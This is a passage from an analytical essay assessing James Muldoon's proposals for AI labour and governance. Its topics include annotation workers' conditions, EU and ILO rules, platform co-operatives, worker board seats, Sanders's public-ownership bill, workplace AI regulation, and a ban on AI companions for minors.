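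The ILO convention also leaves out much of what researchers wanted for data workers. Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues asked in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (2026) for an explicit mention of mental health, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and pay for time spent waiting and training. The final text includes none of these and requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Ratification will also be uneven. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, of the law firm Littler, think the United States is unlikely to ratify the convention.

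### The EU's shrinking due diligence law

The authors' other hope was the European Union's due diligence law, which makes large companies find and address abuses of workers and the environment among their suppliers. In Context's *EU law 'last best hope' to protect ghost workers feeding AI*, Graham said neither China nor the United States would enforce decent standards, and nobody else besides the EU had the power to. He expected American technology companies to fight the law after Donald Trump's return to office, and wondered how Europe would respond.

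Europe narrowed it. The changes took effect on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
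| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| EU-wide rules on civil liability | Yes | No |

Clifford Chance (2026) estimates that the law may now cover 70% fewer companies. The deadline was postponed twice, by a year each time, and Eubelius says no company has to comply until July 2029, five years after the op-ed.

The higher thresholds matter less for Muldoon's purposes than readers might expect from the 70% figure. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in Europe, so the law should still apply to them, though it will miss many smaller companies that buy annotation. The loss of the liability rules is more serious, because a Ugandan annotator who wanted compensation from a European client would now have to rely on national laws, which vary by country.

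### Would better conditions cost people their jobs?

The op-ed acknowledges that if one country regulates outsourced work, the work can quickly move to another. In Graham's example, rules that raise costs in Kenya send the jobs to India, and rules in India then send them to the Philippines. Governments end up choosing between bad jobs and no jobs. He proposes regulating the companies that buy the work instead. European law would still apply to a company that wants European customers, even if it moved its annotation from Nairobi to Manila.

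This is a good answer, and it makes the EU's retreat a bigger setback for Muldoon than the gaps in the ILO treaty. The treaty relies mainly on the country where the workers are, so if Kenya ratified it and its competitors did not, Kenya would run the risk Graham describes. But regulating buyers also has a weakness, because a client worried about its legal duties might leave a country with a poor record, and the workers there would lose their jobs instead of seeing them improve.

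These jobs benefit workers in some ways. Sama calls its approach "impact sourcing", which means hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty. Muldoon and his colleagues cite a three-year randomised trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not. Sama reported that 70% of its impact-sourcing hires in Nairobi had been living on less than $1.90 a day. Workers told the researchers that the job had helped them study, pay off debts and support relatives, and those who had worked at other centres considered Sama one of the better employers.

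Some of the people who benefited were not the sort Sama said it wanted to help. Almost all the interviewees in Gulu had a bachelor's degree, and one manager admitted that graduates were easier to train. Other workers covered their expenses with high-interest loans. Directors in North America earned an estimated $300,000 or more, about 125 times an annotator's salary.

The trial shows that a job at Sama was better than the alternatives, but not that the job had to come with a one-week contract or unpaid Saturdays. Sama's changes in late 2023 suggest that it didn't have to. The real test is whether Sama could keep its clients at the higher cost, and the paper came out too soon after the changes to show whether it did.

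## How does Muldoon want governments to control AI companies?

Muldoon's oldest proposal is to change who owns technology companies. Higher pay and longer contracts would help annotators, but the same investors would still keep the profits and decide what the companies build. He wants governments to help workers and users own more of the digital economy, or at least to put workers on company boards. More recently, he has called for a ban on AI companions for minors.

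### Co-operatives and a United Nations agency

In *Platform Socialism*, Muldoon proposes several kinds of owner for the digital economy, from small co-operatives and city councils to national and international organisations, depending on what each service does.

He told Tribune that people should govern each service at the most local level where it still works well. The couriers in one city could own their delivery app, for example. A council could look after data that its residents collect, as in DECODE, a pilot project in Barcelona and Amsterdam. Residents there put sensors in their neighbourhoods to measure air quality and noise, then shared the readings while keeping their personal information private. Social networks would become a federation of smaller communities with their own moderation rules. Members of different communities could still write to each other, as people with different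 email providers do.

Search engines are harder to run locally. Muldoon thinks one good search engine is enough, but it would need data centres and a huge investment. He suggests a publicly funded engine run by a non-profit foundation, or turning Google into one. For services that cross borders, he proposes a Global Digital Services Organisation, a United Nations agency like the International Labour Organization. A levy on the big technology companies could pay for it at first, and countries' UN contributions later. He offers this as a first attempt "to put some ideas on the table", and admits nobody yet has the language to describe international democratic ownership.

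He expects less from competition law, because breaking up a large technology company might not give its users and workers any more say.

Mahnič (2022), in *Book Review*, found the book refreshing and thought it inspired hope that a socialist platform economy was possible. Its feasibility depends largely on whether co-operatives can pay for the technology.

### What an app cost New York's drivers

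Muldoon has worked with businesses on this problem. *Co-Designing a Food Delivery Co-operative*, by Muldoon, Jones and Siravo, describes interviews and workshops with the five British co-operatives in his food-delivery project. In May 2021 the team published a policy paper and a practical guide to starting such a business. Rich Mason, a former Deliveroo rider, helped with the guide. He founded Wings, a London collective that had delivered free food parcels during the pandemic. Islington Council gave Wings a large start-up grant, and Muldoon planned to evaluate a six-month trial. The project's report was published too early to show whether Wings could manage without the council's money.

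The Drivers Cooperative in New York tried to compete with Uber and Lyft. In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) followed it through its worst year, interviewing founders, drivers and staff and attending their online meetings. The co-operative launched publicly in 2021. By the end of 2022 it had recruited over 9,000 drivers and raised $1.9 million from foundations and a crowdfunding campaign. Its revenue for 2022 was $6.1 million.

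The co-operative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022, but the app still had serious faults. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned $20 to $40. By December 2023, according to one driver, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the co-operative had left after paying its drivers. When Tortorici tried to book a ride from a New York airport in April 2024, the app didn't work because the co-operative had stopped paying for the Google services it ran on.

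That summer fewer than 50 people were driving for the co-operative full time, mostly on subcontracted trips for the city's disabled passengers. The engineers had kept improving the app without them and were offering it to co-operatives in other cities. The New York drivers had reconnected with the app by September 2025. Most members named the app as the turning point in the crisis, but Tortorici also points to the co-operative's thin margins, disputed rules and internal power struggles.

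Other co-operatives have had similar trouble finding money. *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (Tortorici, 2026) presents a survey that counted 27 active platform co-operatives and 60 failures. The active ones reported access to finance as their most serious problem, and 14 of them had attracted no more than $100,000 in investment since they began. This is a good argument for public grants like the one Islington Council gave Wings. New York's drivers ran out of money building a taxi app, so co-operatives that try to build AI may have even more trouble.

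### Can workers own an AI company?

Muldoon concedes that worker-led organisations are harder to build in AI because of the scale of the infrastructure. A co-operative that wanted to train its own version of ChatGPT would have to raise a huge amount of money or rent computers from Big AI, the companies whose power he wants to reduce.

Smaller AI systems are more promising. Transkribus, which reads handwritten documents, belongs to a European co-operative with 230 members in 27 countries. By October 2024 it had 235,000 users and had processed 90 million images, with errors in about 5% of characters. It grew out of two research projects that received €10.6 million in public money, which paid for the expensive early work. Tortorici asks whether Transkribus is an exception or a niche, and whether it will last. It does at least show that a co-operative can run a useful AI system when the task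 is narrow and someone else has paid for the research.

Annotators could also form a co-operative. An outsourcing centre needs computers, an office and clients, but no data centre of its own. A co-operative's members could vote to give themselves year-long contracts, though they would still have to compete on price with centres that offer one-month contracts. Kenya's co-operatives act is outdated and does nothing to support digital co-operatives, according to Co-op News' *Can co-ops address AI labour inequities in East Africa?*

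The Los Angeles Times op-ed that Muldoon wrote with Graham and Cant contains the more practical idea for the largest companies. Its fourth principle is workplace democracy, either through co-operatives or through company boards on which workers hold half the seats. A law on board seats could apply to a company that already has data centres, so nobody would need to raise money for new ones.

Germany has had a version of this for decades. Third Bit's *Control and Alternatives* explains that in companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which hires and oversees the managers. Shareholders keep a slight advantage because they can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has a second vote in a tie. Muldoon and his co-authors want equal power, so they would need another way to settle ties.

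The bigger difficulty is that the op-ed reserves the seats for "workers of the company", but most annotators work for a contractor. At Google, the seats would go to people on Google's payroll, including many well-paid engineers. Some of them own shares and might vote like other investors. If Muldoon is right that annotators put in most of the hours, the people who do most of the work would still have no vote. A law could include workers at a company's suppliers, though the three authors don't propose that.

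### Bernie Sanders and the public's half

The American senator Bernie Sanders has a different plan for the ownership of AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he announced a bill in 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in stock that a public fund would hold. The government would get votes and equal representation on each board, which it could use to block decisions that hurt the public. The fund would start by making direct payments to Americans. Sanders compares it to Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, and to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

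Sanders and Muldoon make a similar complaint. Sanders says companies trained AI on humanity's books, songs and code, mostly without permission or payment. Muldoon told Jaffe that companies repackage "our collective intelligence" and sell it for profit. But Muldoon is wary of this kind of solution. He has criticised twentieth-century nationalisations for often giving workers no say in decisions, and he thinks national ownership is too narrow for companies that operate worldwide. Sanders's fund would pay a retired teacher in Ohio but not an annotator in Kampala whose work went into the same model.

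The two ideas would also conflict over board seats. If the government took half the seats and workers took the other half, the remaining shareholders would have none.

Sanders's plan does solve the problem that defeats most co-operatives, because the public would acquire part of an existing company instead of having to build one. Sanders admits that companies for which AI is only one line of business are complicated cases. These include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the infrastructure that worries Muldoon. A government with a large stake would also profit when AI companies grew, which might make it slower to restrain them.

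According to Sanders, OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds with a stake in AI. The passages he quotes are about sharing the wealth and don't mention votes. Muldoon wants people to help govern the services they depend on, so a fund that sent them a yearly cheque but gave them no vote would leave out much of what he wants.

### Software as the boss

Muldoon and his co-authors think many readers will be most exposed to AI's harms through software that helps manage their jobs. In the Los Angeles Times, they describe British warehouse workers whose day is run by several AI systems. Such systems collect knowledge about how people do a job, break the job into simpler tasks and push workers to go faster. Other software helps employers decide whom to hire and dismiss. When managers present these decisions as neutral, Muldoon wants workers to ask whose interests the software serves.

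The European Union's AI Act puts much of this software in its "high-risk" category, which brings extra duties. The category covers systems used to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor people, or to assign them tasks based on their behaviour or personality. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. The act also bans software designed to infer emotions at work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so workers may have to wait until December 2027 for some of these protections.

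In *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (2025), Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon argue that the act still favours business. They point out that an early Commission paper set out to "promote the development and deployment of AI". During the negotiations, the European Parliament's industry committee asked for more help for start-ups and wanted to encourage companies to adopt AI. The three authors think the Parliament put markets, consumers and justice first by giving the lead to its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties.

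Some of this evidence is weak. A government can promote AI and protect workers in the same law, and a civil liberties committee is not a business lobby. Moore and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that the act gives people no way to reject AI altogether. A warehouse worker has a right to know that software will measure their speed, but the act doesn't let them refuse. However, member states can pass laws that are better for workers, so a national parliament could still grant a right to refuse, or a strong union could win one.

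The three also claim that there is little evidence that AI benefits workers in the long term, and that it is more likely to harm them. This is too sweeping, because a program that sets a warehouse worker's pace is very different from one that an accountant chooses to use for dull tasks. Muldoon's own question about whose interests the software serves is a better test, because the answer could differ between the two cases.

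The British think tank IPPR has proposed something between the right to know and the right to refuse. Its *Strike while AI is hot* recommends a law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult their staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. Like Muldoon, IPPR also wants workers on company boards. Negotiation would probably help warehouse workers more than disclosure alone, provided they had a union to negotiate for them.

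### A ban on AI companions for minors

Muldoon's call to regulate AI companions is newer and more direct. On Democracy Now! in August 2026, he said minors should be banned from using these chatbots. He also wanted much stricter rules to stop companies from designing them to be addictive, manipulative or controlling, and from letting them give dangerous advice.

His evidence comes largely from the interviews in *Love Machines*. He told the programme that interest in AI companions had "exploded" over two years. Some people have a chatbot with a name and a backstory, while others discuss their problems with ChatGPT or Claude as they would with a life coach. Lamar, who wanted to raise adopted children with his AI girlfriend, planned to tell the adoption agency he was single. The chatbot insisted that it would be as good a mother as a human.

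*Cruel Companionship*, Muldoon's academic paper with Jul Jeonghyun Parke, argues that companion apps profit from loneliness. That gives companies a reason to keep users attached even when those users would be better off logging out. The interviews are good evidence of how strong such attachments can become, but they can't show how many users are harmed. Lamar is an adult, so his story doesn't support a ban on minors. It better supports rules on design, which would protect users of any age.

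### Have four in five young people used a companion?

The *Democracy Now!* interviewer said Muldoon had found that four in five young people had interacted with an AI companion, and that about half did so regularly. Muldoon didn't dispute this, but the interviewer didn't say who the "young people" were or what counted as a companion.

Muldoon's own description on the programme was broad enough to include someone who asks ChatGPT what to do about a difficult friend. If the figure includes people like that, it doesn't show how many young people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

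A ban would also need a precise definition, and Muldoon said only that minors should be kept off "these kinds of chatbots". If it covered only apps sold as companions, such as Replika, a 15-year-old could still have much the same conversation with ChatGPT. But a ban on every chatbot that will discuss a user's feelings would also take away a tool that many teenagers use for homework.

Another objection is that a company can't keep children out without checking everyone's age, so adults would have to show an identity document or have their faces scanned. They would be giving this information to a business that may also know about their marriage, health and sexual fantasies, which is awkward for someone as critical of technology companies as Muldoon. A law could reduce the risk by having a separate service confirm users' ages without passing on their names.

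Banning minors could also hurt some of the people the ban is meant to protect. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may have nobody else to talk to late at night. The case for banning manipulative design is stronger, because a lonely teenager could still have the conversation without the tricks that make it hard to leave.

### The rules in California and China

In the United States, most of the legislative activity is in the states. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, counted more than 1,300 AI bills in state legislatures in the first half of 2026, some of them about companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least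 every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law also requires measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors. It doesn't ban minors from using companions, so Muldoon's proposal goes a good deal further.

China has been stricter, and Muldoon says its regulations are making companies withdraw products. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to prevent minors from becoming dependent on or addicted to chatbots. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use one for emotional companionship.

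Muldoon doesn't present China as a model. He warns that its rules also censor what chatbots can say about politics and require companies to monitor conversations for signs of dissent. Much of his description matches the 2023 rules, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to report people who use the service for illegal activities. In China, those activities can include political speech.

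Almost any serious protection requires some monitoring, since a company can't help a suicidal user without noticing what they have written. Under California's law, the company must then point that person to a crisis service. In China, the company may report users to the authorities for writing something illegal.
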